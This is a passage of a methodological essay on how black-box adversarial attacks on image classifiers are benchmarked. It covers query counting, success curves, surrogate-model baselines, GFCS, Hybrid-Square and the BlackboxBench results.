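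The choice matters for prior-guided attacks because many of them use far more queries when the surrogate stops helping. In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced SWITCH, which moves the image along the surrogate's gradient and tries the opposite direction if the loss doesn't rise. This takes one or two queries per step. An extended version uses about 50 more queries to estimate a gradient when neither direction works. They say this version may be less query-efficient than the basic one but has a much higher success rate. An average over successful attacks includes the extended version's extra queries but leaves out the basic version's failures. In their supplement, they count each failure as 10,000 queries, and SWITCH then has a lower average than a version that never reverses direction.

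The distortion doesn't always favour a paper's new attack. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, reports means of 1,665 and 1,232 queries for two versions that succeeded on nearly every image. The strongest baseline, a version of Bandits, needed three to four times as many queries although it succeeded on only 80% of images. Including the queries the baseline spent on failed attacks would probably have widened SimBA's lead.

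### The budget changes the average too

A larger budget can make an attack look worse by raising its average query count over successes. Attack B would average 150 queries with a limit of 1,000, because it would solve only the 80 easier images, but it averages 500 with a limit of 10,000, when it solves all 100. Zheng and colleagues set the limit at 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would not have produced any adversarial examples within 10,000. A targeted attack's higher average therefore partly reflects its higher limit.

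Success rates have the same problem. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, points out that papers define success differently and that some definitions include no query budget. It cites Square Attack, with a reported success rate of 92.2% on Inception-v3, and the ZO-ADMM attack, with 100%. These rates alone cannot show which attack is stronger, because an attack with no limit on queries or perturbation size is more likely to succeed.

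### Success curves and paired comparisons

For each number of queries $q$, a success curve shows the share $F(q)$ of images that an attack has solved within $q$ queries, so evaluators don't have to choose a single budget. Attack A's curve jumps to 80% at 200 queries and stays there. Attack B's reaches 80% at 150 queries and 100% at 1,900, so it is never below A's. An attacker limited to 500 queries only needs to compare the curves at 500.

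The curve also contains the corrected mean, which equals the area above the curve up to the budget:

$$\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr)$$

For attack A this is 200 queries during which no image has fallen, plus 9,800 during which a fifth remain, which gives $200+0.2\times 9{,}800=2{,}160$.

Plotting success rate against the number of queries can reveal differences that final success rates hide. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' ImageNet plots, Square Attack's lead on Inception-v3 was largest between 100 and 1,000 queries, where its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than any other attack's. SimBA eventually stopped improving because it cannot correct its earlier choices, while Bandits kept improving, so a larger budget would help Bandits more.

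*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) also plots the average number of queries that each attack needs to reach a given success rate. At 80%, this gives the correct order for the example, with 200 queries for A and 150 for B. However, two attacks can reach 80% on different images, and one set may be easier than the other.

A paired comparison deals with this by comparing the attacks image by image. In the example, B needs fewer queries on all 80 images that both attacks solve, and only B solves the other 20. An evaluation should report both results, because an average over the 80 shared successes would leave out the 20 images that only B solves.

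In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) similarly warned that an ordinary average can penalise the attack with the higher success rate. They therefore also averaged over only the images that NES had fooled, and their attack's query saving over Bandits grew from 33% to 53%. The 53% applies to an easier set, because it excludes the images that NES failed to fool.

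### When the first guess works

Many test images are very easy to attack. In tests by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack's first random perturbation fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images. The attack makes this perturbation before it receives any feedback, so the 35% doesn't measure how well it searches. That figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, given the 100 test images they describe. Their usual L-infinity limit was 16/255 (about 0.063), and a smaller limit would presumably leave fewer images this easy.

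When a test set contains many easy images, the median query count is a poor guide to the rest. If an attack succeeds on 35% of images at the first query, the next easiest 15% determine the median, and these are less than a quarter of the images that require any search. Suppose two attacks both solve 35% of images in one query and the next 20% in 50 queries, but one solves the remaining 45% in 300 queries each and the other in 3,000. Both have a median of 50 queries, while their means are about 145 and 1,360. If an attack fails on more than half of the images and each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the median is 10,000.

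Claims of very low query counts need a similar check. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports untargeted success above 95% on every ImageNet target tested, including Inception-v3, with typically one to three queries per image. That is far above 35%, so random perturbations are unlikely to explain it. But an attack that stops after one to three queries has received almost no feedback. Its success must come mainly from what the attacker prepared locally, so the appropriate baseline is a transfer attack. Suya and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks reached nearly 100% against ordinary classifiers when the perturbation limit was large enough. A success rate above 95% therefore doesn't by itself show that the new method outperforms existing transfer attacks.

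Harder tests show the differences between attacks more clearly. When Suya and colleagues halved the perturbation limit to 8/255, success rates for some transfer attacks fell below 60%. Against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. Very strict limits can shrink the differences again, so intermediate limits are the most informative. In tests of score-based attacks by Zheng and colleagues, none exceeded 31% success at a limit of 1/255, while at 32/255 all reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%.

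### Images that the target already gets wrong

If the target misclassifies an image before the attack, counting that image as a zero-query success credits the attack with the classifier's mistake. Suppose a ResNet-50 classifies 76% of images correctly, and an attack succeeds on 90% of those, using 100 queries each time. Counting the misclassified images as successes raises the success rate from 90% to about 92% and lowers the mean over successes from 100 queries to about 74.

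Counting images that a model already misclassifies as zero-query successes distorts results most for the classifiers that are hardest to attack. Training a model to resist adversarial examples often makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, and one such ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench classifies only 43% of ImageNet images correctly. Counting the other 57% this way would give every attack a median of zero queries on this model.

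Zheng and colleagues avoid this in their success rates, which cover only images that the target initially classifies correctly. But their plot of how difficult each image is for score-based attacks records misclassified images as zero queries, so those zeros don't show that an attack was efficient. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) excludes misclassified images, leaving 9,498 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its new attack, RIBA, used a mean of 107 queries, and Square Attack used 147. Both succeeded on every image, so the treatment of failures cannot affect their order. RIBA also had the higher success rate at every lower query limit shown.

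The test set has to exclude images that the target itself misclassifies. Ma, Cheng and colleagues selected 1,000 images that an Inception-v3 network classified correctly, but their targets included other networks, which could have misclassified some of those images. Suya and colleagues chose 100 images that all of their targets classified correctly. This tests every target on the same images, but those images may be harder to attack than average. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the target's decision boundary, where its answer changes, take more queries to attack, and images that several networks classify correctly probably tend to be farther from it.

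### Would another thousand images give the same ranking?

Most ImageNet experiments use 1,000 pictures, one from each class. To test whether the choice of pictures matters, Zheng and colleagues drew five such sets at random from the validation images and ran the attacks on each. Average success rates and query counts changed little, and the attacks ranked in the same order as in their main results.

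Results for single images varied widely. In a separate analysis, Zheng and colleagues compared five random images within each class and found large differences in both success and query counts. The two findings are compatible because averaging over $n$ independently chosen images divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. For a success rate, the standard deviation is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

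This is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, 5 points for 100 and 7 points for 50. The resampling test therefore supports the usual practice of using 1,000 images but provides little evidence about smaller tests. *GRAPE* plots its success curves from 50 images per dataset, so a single image moves a curve by two percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also drew all five of their sets from the same collection of photographs, so the stable ranking may not hold for a different kind of image.

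Testing every attack on the same images reduces this noise, because some images are hard for all of them. Suppose two attacks' query counts each have a standard deviation of 1,000 across images, and the correlation between the counts is 0.8. If each attack is tested on a separate set of 100 images, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 141 queries. Testing both on the same 100 images reduces it to about 63, which would take 500 images per attack if the sets were separate.

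### Attacks tested under an unfamiliar norm

An attack can also do badly because the experimenter switched to a different norm for measuring the perturbation. The attack of Moon and colleagues changes every pixel value by exactly plus or minus $\epsilon$ and searches for the best combination of signs. Under an L-infinity limit, these combinations are the corners of the permitted region, and attacks with full access to the gradient mostly end up at corners too. Under an L2 limit, the permitted region is a ball, which has no corners to search.

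Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one, with limits of 0.03 for L-infinity and 3 for L2. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of 11.6. Scaling this pattern down to meet the L2 limit would reduce each change to about 0.008, or two brightness levels. A poor L2 result may therefore reflect how the attack was adapted more than the original idea.

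The opposite change may have lowered SimBA's success rate. Its original paper measures perturbations by L2 distance and reports nearly 100% success, but SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images when Wu and colleagues tested it with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. With 1,000 queries, an attack that changes one pixel at a time can alter at most 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, each by no more than 0.05, whereas Square Attack changes every pixel with its first query. In the RIBA experiment, SimBA succeeded 99.8% of the time under an L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 images, which have only 1,024 pixels.

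The choice of norm can favour one family of attacks. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better when the goal is the smallest possible perturbation, while those that search without gradients tend to do better under a fixed limit on its size, especially an L-infinity one.

### Measuring time instead of queries

Suya and colleagues also compared attacks by running time, which includes the local computation that query counts leave out.

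The first comparison was between two label-only attacks on Inception-v3, BayesOpt and RayS. BayesOpt chooses each query by fitting a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to all the answers so far. RayS uses a search that needs much less computation. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at low query counts, but RayS did significantly better when both attacks had the same running time. An attacker who pays for each query or fears detection might choose BayesOpt, while one with unlimited queries and little computing power might choose RayS.

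BayesOpt slows down because its Gaussian process needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of queries, which means a million entries after 1,000 queries and 100 million after 10,000. So Suya and colleagues limited BayesOpt to 1,000 queries and gave RayS 10,000, as in the original papers.

When the target returned all its scores, Square Attack did better than the score-based version of BayesOpt on both measures. BayesOpt's careful query selection gave it no advantage in this setting, even at the low query counts it was designed for.

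Running time is also useful for comparing transfer attacks. Researchers usually give these attacks the same number of local iterations, although an iteration can take much longer in one attack than in another. Suya and colleagues compared MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM, two methods that repeatedly adjust the image using surrogate gradients, in targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201. MIDI-FGSM was slightly worse at equal numbers of iterations, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of five images. With enough iterations, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%.

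Running an attack longer does not always help. Against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, one transfer attack in the same study did best after about ten iterations, although its loss on the surrogates kept increasing. The attacker cannot find this peak without testing examples on the target, so a researcher who reports the peak result has used information that a transfer attacker doesn't have.

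The total time of an attack on a remote service is the local computing time plus the time spent waiting for answers. Wu and colleagues measured 447 milliseconds per query for Google Cloud Vision. At that rate, an attack with 100 queries and ten minutes of computation takes about 645 seconds, while an attack with 1,000 queries and negligible computation takes 447 seconds. If a faster processor cuts the ten minutes to one, the first attack takes about 105 seconds and becomes the faster of the two, although neither algorithm has changed.

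Software has a similar effect. Suya and colleagues tried another Bayesian attack, but its published code ran extremely slowly and they could not reproduce its reported success. A more efficient implementation might have changed the result. They ran their own experiments one at a time on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and chose batches small enough for every attack to fit in its memory. *STROKE* reports seconds per image on an H200, a far more powerful data-centre processor. Comparing the two papers' times would require rerunning the attacks on the same machine.

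## What happens when older attacks are given the same surrogates?

When a new attack with surrogates beats an old one without them, the improvement may come from the new search method or from the surrogates. Giving the old attack the same surrogates helps separate the two effects. Suya and colleagues did this for Square Attack and compared it with ODS-RGF, a random-direction search that Tashiro and colleagues guided with surrogate gradients. Without surrogates, Square Attack needed almost twice as many queries as ODS-RGF, but with them it needed less than a tenth as many.

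### What a baseline without surrogates can show

A baseline without surrogates can show how much a surrogate improves a particular search. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF against the same estimator without its prior, and Yan and colleagues compared Subspace Attack with Bandits.

Neither comparison shows that the new attack makes the best use of its surrogates, since some other old attack might improve more with the same networks. Testing this requires comparing attacks that all have surrogates.

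Tashiro and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison. In the matched one, ODS-RGF and P-RGF attacked a ResNet-50 using the same single ResNet-34 surrogate and at most 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, ODS-RGF succeeded on 92.0% of images, P-RGF on 65.3%, and the same estimator without a surrogate on 25.0%. ODS-RGF also beat P-RGF when a VGG-19 replaced the ResNet-34, although ODS-RGF's success rate fell to 45.7%. The ODS directions therefore improved this estimator more than P-RGF's prior did.

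The unmatched comparison tested ODS-RGF, now with four surrogates, against Square Attack with none. The target was again a ResNet-50, tested on 300 ImageNet images. The perturbation limit was 5 for L2 and 0.05 for L-infinity. The query budget was 20,000 for untargeted attacks and 60,000 for targeted ones.

| Goal and norm | Square Attack, no surrogates | ODS-RGF, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, L2 | 99.7%, 647 queries | 100%, 144 queries |
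| Targeted, L2 | 96.7%, 11,647 queries | 99.0%, 1,285 queries |
| Untargeted, L-infinity | 100%, 60 queries | 100%, 78 queries |
| Targeted, L-infinity | 100%, 2,317 queries | 97.7%, 1,242 queries |

Tashiro and colleagues list the number of surrogates beside each result and describe Square Attack as the state of the art when surrogates are not allowed, so a careful reader could see the mismatch. But in their introduction they claim better query efficiency than Square Attack without this qualification, and one of the four rows contradicts that claim.

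The gap between ODS-RGF and Square Attack in the targeted L-infinity row is also smaller than it looks. ODS-RGF failed on seven of the 300 images (2.3%). If each failure had counted as 60,000 queries, the mean would be at least 1,400, so the reported mean of 1,242 must exclude failures. Counting them at the full budget gives ODS-RGF a mean of about 2,600, higher than Square Attack's 2,317.

### Square Attack with a transfer start

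Suya and colleagues chose the targeted L-infinity test for their experiment. Their attack, Hybrid-Square, puts a transfer attack in front of Square Attack:

1. Use the surrogates to create a candidate adversarial example for each image.
2. Send each candidate to the target.
3. Run Square Attack on the images whose candidates failed.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
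| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

*Hybrid Batch Attacks*, by Suya and colleagues, used this idea before ODS-RGF appeared, so a baseline of this kind was available when Tashiro and colleagues wrote their paper.

Hybrid-Square's mean is about a twentieth of Square Attack's. Most of the saving probably comes from images that never reached the search. Let $r$ be the share of images whose candidates failed and $c_r$ the mean number of queries that Square Attack needed on them. Every image also takes one query to test its candidate, so the overall mean is

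$$1+r\,c_r$$

If Square Attack needed its usual 2,317 queries on the remaining images, then

$$r=\frac{117-1}{2{,}317}\approx 0.05$$

About 5% of the images, or 15 of 300, would have remained, and the transfer attack would have solved the other 95% with one query each. This is an inference, because Suya and colleagues do not report the transfer rate. It changes with the cost assumed for the remaining images:

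| Mean queries on the remaining images | Share that remained | Images out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.6% | 35 |
| 2,317 | 5.0% | 15 |
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 3 or 4 |

Images that resist transfer may well be harder for Square Attack too. In that case fewer than 5% remained, and the transfer attack accounted for even more of the successes. But the remaining images could have been easier, and more than 5% could have remained, if Square Attack started from the failed candidate, which may already have been close to the desired class. Suya and colleagues do not specify whether it started there or from the original image.

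As a rough check, one of their strongest targeted transfer attacks reached about 85% success in another experiment, against a DenseNet-201 with a looser L-infinity limit of 16/255. If Hybrid-Square's candidates had transferred at that rate, the remaining 15% of images would have needed only about 770 queries each, a third of Square Attack's usual mean. So either the candidates transferred unusually well to the ResNet-50 or the remaining images needed fewer queries than average.

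The very high transfer rate could also mean that the surrogates included a copy of the target, which would make the comparison void. Tashiro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, using a VGG-19, a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNet-v2 as surrogates. Suya and colleagues state that their experiment follows this setup, but for details of the transfer step they refer to an appendix that lists different surrogates, including a ResNet-50. According to the appendix, the surrogates and targets do not overlap, so the attacker probably did not have a copy of the target, but the list still conflicts with the stated setup. The appendix also gives the perturbation limit as 16/255, or about 0.063, compared with 0.05 in the original test.

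The figures for Square Attack and ODS-RGF match those of Tashiro and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that Suya and colleagues copied them and ran only Hybrid-Square. Their code is public, so rerunning all three attacks on the same images could settle both questions.

Chance is a smaller worry. 15 of the 300 images remained, and one that took 10,000 queries would add 33 to the overall mean, so the exact figure of 117 is not very stable. But those 15 images would have had to take nearly 25,000 queries each for the mean to reach ODS-RGF's 1,242.

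### Did the better search win?

If the setup was sound, the experiment shows that a transfer start helped far more than steering the search with ODS directions. It does not show that Square Attack's search is better than ODS-RGF's when both have surrogates, because ODS-RGF did not get a transfer start. With one, it might also have fooled the model on most images at the first query, and the ranking would then have depended on the few remaining images.

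Tashiro and colleagues had tried this combination themselves, in an appendix. They created candidates with SI-NI-DIM, a transfer attack that averages gradients over rescaled and otherwise altered copies of the image, and started ODS-RGF from them. The baseline was TREMBA, the attack that searches through a trained generator. Both attacks had the same four surrogates, and the test covered 1,000 ImageNet images. These are the targeted results:

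| Target model | TREMBA | SI-NI-DIM, then ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.6%, 975 queries | 99.4%, 634 queries |
| ResNet-34 | 96.7%, 1,421 queries | 98.7%, 1,578 queries |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.5%, 1,151 queries | 98.2%, 1,550 queries |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.0%, 1,163 queries | 98.3%, 2,006 queries |

Tashiro and colleagues call the two attacks comparable, which is about right. TREMBA needed fewer queries on three of the four targets, but it also required training a generator for every target class, which the other attack did not.

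The transfer start did not bring the mean anywhere near 117 here. The surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, all older or smaller designs, and their candidates probably transferred less often. The targets and the search also differ from those in the Hybrid-Square test, so comparing the two experiments can't show why the results differ.

### GFCS, a deliberately simple attack

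Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, asked how little machinery an attack needs once it has surrogates. Their answer was GFCS ("gradient first, coimage second"). At each step it works as follows:

1. Pick one of the surrogates at random and compute the gradient of its loss at the current picture, scaled to length 1.
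2. Move the picture a fixed distance along this gradient, pull it back inside the L2 limit if needed, and query the target. If the target's loss has not risen, try the opposite direction.
3. Keep the first move that raises the loss. If neither does, repeat with another surrogate.
4. If every surrogate has failed at this picture, try ODS directions until one works, then go back to gradients.

The coimage is the set of directions to which the surrogate responds. Near any picture, a network with 1,000 outputs responds to at most 1,000 independent directions, whereas a picture for Inception-v3 has 268,203 values. If the target's gradient lay entirely within the coimage, a direction drawn uniformly at random from the coimage would have an expected squared cosine of 1/1,000 with the gradient, about 268 times as high as in the full space. ODS directions always lie in the coimage, which makes them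 a sensible backup.

GFCS resembles the extended version of SWITCH, except that SWITCH falls back on random directions in the full image space. Lord and colleagues attribute SWITCH's weaker published results to this difference, but they did not test SWITCH themselves.

The experiments used untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, with 2,000 correctly classified images for each, a budget of 10,000 queries and P-RGF's L2 limit of $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$. All the attacks in the table used the same surrogate, a ResNet-152. The figures are median query counts. Success rates were at least 98.6%.

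| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, own settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA++ | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| LeBA | 8 | Code crashed | 27 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

This is a much closer match than the comparison between ODS-RGF and Square Attack. Lord and colleagues also fixed some of the older code, which had put attacks at a disadvantage by feeding Inception-v3's larger images to surrogates built for smaller ones without resizing them. GFCS beat LeBA even though LeBA had the advantage of learning from attacks on 1,000 other images before the test, and the medians leave those queries out.

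The two P-RGF rows show that attack settings can also make a comparison unfair. When P-RGF used ODS-RGF's step size and number of directions, its median on VGG-16 fell from 128 queries to 48, close to ODS-RGF's 44, and it overtook ODS-RGF on ResNet-50. With the four surrogates from the ODS experiments, it also led on Inception-v3, with 60 queries to ODS-RGF's 77. SimBA-ODS, which uses ODS directions in SimBA, improved even more when its step size was increased tenfold. Its median on VGG-16 fell from 117 queries to 15.

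Equal surrogates therefore don't make a comparison fair if the older attack runs with settings that suit it badly. Tashiro and colleagues may have avoided this problem in their matched test, since they list the same step size and number of directions for the whole comparison. In that test, ODS-RGF still needed fewer queries on average (133 compared with 211 for untargeted L2 attacks).

Lord and colleagues tested Square Attack only without surrogates, so they did not compare GFCS with Hybrid-Square. The published results for these two attacks can't be compared directly because they use different norms and attack goals. At a tighter L2 limit of 5, GFCS with one surrogate still led at low query counts, but its final success rate was slightly lower than that of ODS-RGF.

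### Taking the attacks apart

Four runs on the same images can show where an attack's performance comes from:

| Run | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only | Creates an example locally and sends it once | How many images need no search |
| Search only | Runs the older attack without surrogates | How hard the images are without a prior |
| Transfer start plus search | Sends the local example, then runs the older attack on failures | What surrogates are worth when used in the simplest way |
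| Full method | Runs the new attack | Whether its way of using surrogates adds anything |

The difference between the last two runs is the gain from the new method. If the new attack doesn't begin with a transfer attack, it should also be run with one, so that both searches work on the same remaining images.

In the targeted L-infinity test, published figures are available for three of the four rows: 2,317 queries for search only, 117 for transfer start plus search, and 1,242 for the full method. The surrogate-only rate is missing, so the share of remaining images has to be inferred.

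The ablation by Lord and colleagues divides GFCS differently. One version uses only the surrogate's gradients. The other is SimBA-ODS with the longer step, which is GFCS's backup running alone. The table gives success rates and median queries with one surrogate. With gradients alone, the median was the same as for GFCS on the first two targets, but Inception-v3 had no median because most attacks failed.

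| Target model | Gradients only | ODS directions only | GFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6%, 6 queries | 99.7%, 15 queries | 99.9%, 6 queries |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9%, 4 queries | 99.9%, 11 queries | 99.9%, 4 queries |
| Inception-v3 | 38.3% | 98.5%, 36 queries | 98.6%, 18 queries |

GFCS is fast because it uses gradients, and it has a backup for when they fail. With one surrogate, the gradient-only version has nothing left to try once both directions fail. With four surrogates, it has more directions to try, and its success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.7%.

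"Gradients only" still queries the target after every proposed move and keeps only the moves that help, so it is not a surrogate-only attack. A surrogate-only attack would take all its steps locally and send the target one image. Lord and colleagues tested neither such an attack nor an older search with a transfer start, so their experiment cannot show how close an ordinary transfer attack would have come to GFCS's low median query count. Any attack with a transfer start has a median of one query if more than half of its transferred images succeed.

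They also tested whether the attacker needs a surrogate during the attack. They collected adversarial directions from a sample of images, extracted the most common patterns, and had SimBA try these in a fixed order on every picture. The patterns worked better than changing single pixels, but no better overall than smooth wave patterns, which need no surrogate. GFCS was far more efficient than either. Much of a surrogate's value therefore seems to come from supplying a new gradient for the picture as the attack changes it.

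### When transfer is weak

A defender of ODS-RGF could reply that one overturned result covers one target and one kind of attack. Hybrid-Square depends on candidates that transfer, and it loses most of its advantage when they don't. If the remaining images take Square Attack's usual number of queries, a transfer start that succeeds on a share $p$ of images brings its mean below ODS-RGF's only if

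$$1+(1-p)\,c_{\text{Square}}<c_{\text{ODS-RGF}}$$

The required transfer rates, based on the means reported by Tashiro and colleagues, vary a great deal:

| Goal and norm | Transfer rate needed |
|---|---|
| Untargeted, L-infinity | None, apart from the cost of the test query |
| Targeted, L-infinity | 46% |
| Untargeted, L2 | 78% |
| Targeted, L2 | 89% |

So in the two L2 tests, ODS-RGF could keep its lead even if most candidates transferred. Suya and colleagues did not test these settings. The thresholds exclude ODS-RGF's failures and are based on a fixed mean for it, although surrogates that produce poor candidates will probably supply poor search directions too.

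Surrogates can even make an older attack worse. Tashiro and colleagues attacked a ResNeXt-101 trained to resist adversarial examples. SimBA without a surrogate succeeded on 89.0% of images with a mean of 2,824 queries. When SimBA-ODS took its directions from an ordinary ResNet-50, success fell to 80.0% and the mean rose to 4,337. A surrogate that was also adversarially trained raised success to 98.0% and cut the mean to 1,066. Adding the ordinary ResNet-50 to this surrogate left success unchanged but raised the mean to 1,304.

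The same effect can occur with ordinary targets. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, SimBA without surrogates needed a mean of 7,114 queries and succeeded on 97.0% of images. Using directions from a VGG-19 alone raised the mean to 9,769 queries and lowered the success rate to 88.0%, while using directions from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 together reduced the mean to 3,381 queries, with a 98.0% success rate.

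A transfer start is less risky than taking every search direction from the surrogate, because it wastes only one query per image if every candidate fails and the search then begins from the original image. This is one reason to include the simple combination as a baseline even where transfer is expected to be poor.

GFCS falls between the two because it can drop a failing gradient but draws its backup directions from the same surrogates. In a targeted test on 1,000 ImageNet images with four surrogates, it kept a considerable advantage over SimBA-ODS, the only baseline. But the attack needed the backup at some point for more than half of the images, and Lord and colleagues conclude that it would have failed most of the time without it.

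## What did BlackboxBench find, and were its conditions matched?

Zheng and colleagues tested far more attacks than the matched tests described so far, which compared a few at a time. Their BlackboxBench, which first appeared in 2023 and in a journal version in 2025, puts 59 attacks published between 2017 and 2023 into one code base. MCG, whose generator learns from a large set of earlier attacks, ranked first among the score-based attacks, and its closest rivals also use surrogates. But 11 of the 16 score-based attacks have no surrogate, so the ranking reflects access to surrogates as well as search method.

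### The design of the benchmark

An evaluation in BlackboxBench is one attack run on one dataset against one target in one attack setting. Transfer attacks account for almost nine tenths of the total:

| Type of attack | Attacks | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 16 | 988 |
| Label-only | 13 | 630 |
| Transfer | 30 | 13,332 |
| Total | 59 | 14,950 |

BlackboxBench tests query-based attacks against six classifiers on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and eight on 1,000 ImageNet images. Five of these 14 classifiers are adversarially trained, meaning their training data included adversarial examples. The ImageNet classifiers without adversarial training are ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and two newer designs, a ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

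The four attack settings combine two goals (untargeted and targeted) with two norms (L-infinity and L2). The L-infinity limit is 0.03 on both datasets, and the L2 limit is 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10. For targeted attacks, Zheng and colleagues choose the class in the middle of the target model's ranking for the original picture, which is around 500th on ImageNet.

BlackboxBench runs every score-based attack through the same loop of four code blocks, which pick a starting point, query the target, use the scores to produce a new perturbation, and decide whether to keep it. The attacks differ mainly in the block that produces perturbations, which reduces the chance that unrelated programming choices affect the ranking. The benchmark reports the success rate, and it reports the average and median number of queries for successful attacks only.

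### The ranking of the score-based attacks

Zheng and colleagues sort the 16 attacks into three families. The table lists the attack of Moon and colleagues as Parsimonious. PPBA and BABIES search over wave patterns instead of single pixels, and ZO-signSGD changes the image using the signs of an estimated gradient. AdvFlow and NP-Attack use generative networks to propose perturbations.

| Family | Attacks | Best performer |
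|---|---|---|
| Random search | SimBA, Parsimonious, Square Attack, PPBA, BABIES | Square Attack |
| Gradient estimation | NES, Bandits, ZO-signSGD, SignHunter, AdvFlow, NP-Attack | SignHunter |
| Combination with surrogates | Subspace Attack, P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack, MCG | MCG, with P-RGF close behind |

The ranking is based mainly on charts for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the text gives few exact values. In untargeted attacks under the L-infinity limit, MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached the highest success rates with the fewest queries. Almost all of the 16 attacks eventually succeeded on most images, so they differed mainly in how many queries they needed. AdvFlow, for example, reached a high success rate but needed many queries for every image.

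Using a surrogate is not enough to put an attack in this leading group. Subspace Attack uses surrogates too, but in the tests with different perturbation limits, Zheng and colleagues place it alongside Square Attack, SignHunter, AdvFlow and PPBA, which use none. Feng and colleagues had also found it less efficient than P-RGF and CG-Attack.

P-RGF's position close to MCG is more surprising, because P-RGF needs no trained generator. Zheng and colleagues write that combining attacks with surrogates emerged as a strategy in 2022 and ended a period in which most attacks improved either efficiency or success but not both. However, P-RGF and Subspace Attack both date from 2019. The benchmark cites the 2022 journal version of P-RGF, which may explain part of the apparent turning point.

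ResNet-50 is also one of the easier targets. Zheng and colleagues found it and VGG-19 more vulnerable than ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16. The ranking of attacks held on a new sample of test images, but it may not hold for a vision transformer, especially if the surrogates are convolutional networks, whose gradients are more like a ResNet's than a transformer's.

### Attacks on defended models

For the tests against defences, Zheng and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 and a budget of 100,000 queries. They tested three approaches to defence:

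- Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Two of the targets were ResNets trained this way.
- Random Noise Defense (RND) adds random noise to each input, which makes small differences between scores unreliable.
- Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts the returned scores so that they lead a score-based attack in the wrong direction. It comes in two versions, which use different functions to adjust the scores.

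MCG had the highest success rate and the lowest query count against these defences. Its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50. Query counts across the score-based attacks ranged from a few thousand to 30,000–40,000.

The defences affected success rates and query counts differently. Adversarial training lowered success rates considerably but left query counts similar. RND mostly made attacks use more queries and left their success rates about the same or slightly lower. AAA lowered success rates, and the attacks that still succeeded used fewer queries.

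Zheng and colleagues take the AAA result as a sign that the defence is efficient. The drop in attack success supports this, but the drop in queries doesn't, because the average excludes failed attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of images with a mean of 5,000 queries, and a defence reduces this to the easiest 40%, with a mean of 1,000. The reported mean falls by four fifths, but if each failure counts as 100,000 queries, the mean rises from 14,500 to 60,400.

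One of the adversarially trained models is a weak test of the method. According to the benchmark's list of models, it was trained to resist changes of up to 1/255, but the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, or about 7.7/255.

MCG's result on the adversarially trained models is also hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer very poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. They attribute this to the models' reliance on different spatial frequencies, or scales of detail in the image. An ordinary surrogate should therefore have been a poor guide to these targets, but Zheng and colleagues do not say which kind MCG had. MCG may have overcome the mismatch by learning from the target's responses, or it may have had an adversarially trained surrogate, which worked better for Tashiro and colleagues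 against an adversarially trained target.

The label-only attacks show a different pattern. CISA, which starts with a transfer attack and then uses a surrogate's gradients to guide its search, led on undefended models. SignFlip and RayS, which don't use a surrogate, did best against the defended models, with success rates above 70% throughout. The discussion of defences omits CISA's result, so it is unclear how far CISA fell behind them.

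### Did the surrogate attacks lead at every perturbation limit?

Zheng and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit from 1/255 to 32/255. They conclude that CG-Attack, BASES, P-RGF and MCG perform better than the other attacks at any limit. The success rates they give for the two ends of the range contradict this:

| Attack | Surrogate | Success at 1/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
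| MCG | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack | Yes | At most 31% | 100% |
| Square Attack | No | 31% | 100% |
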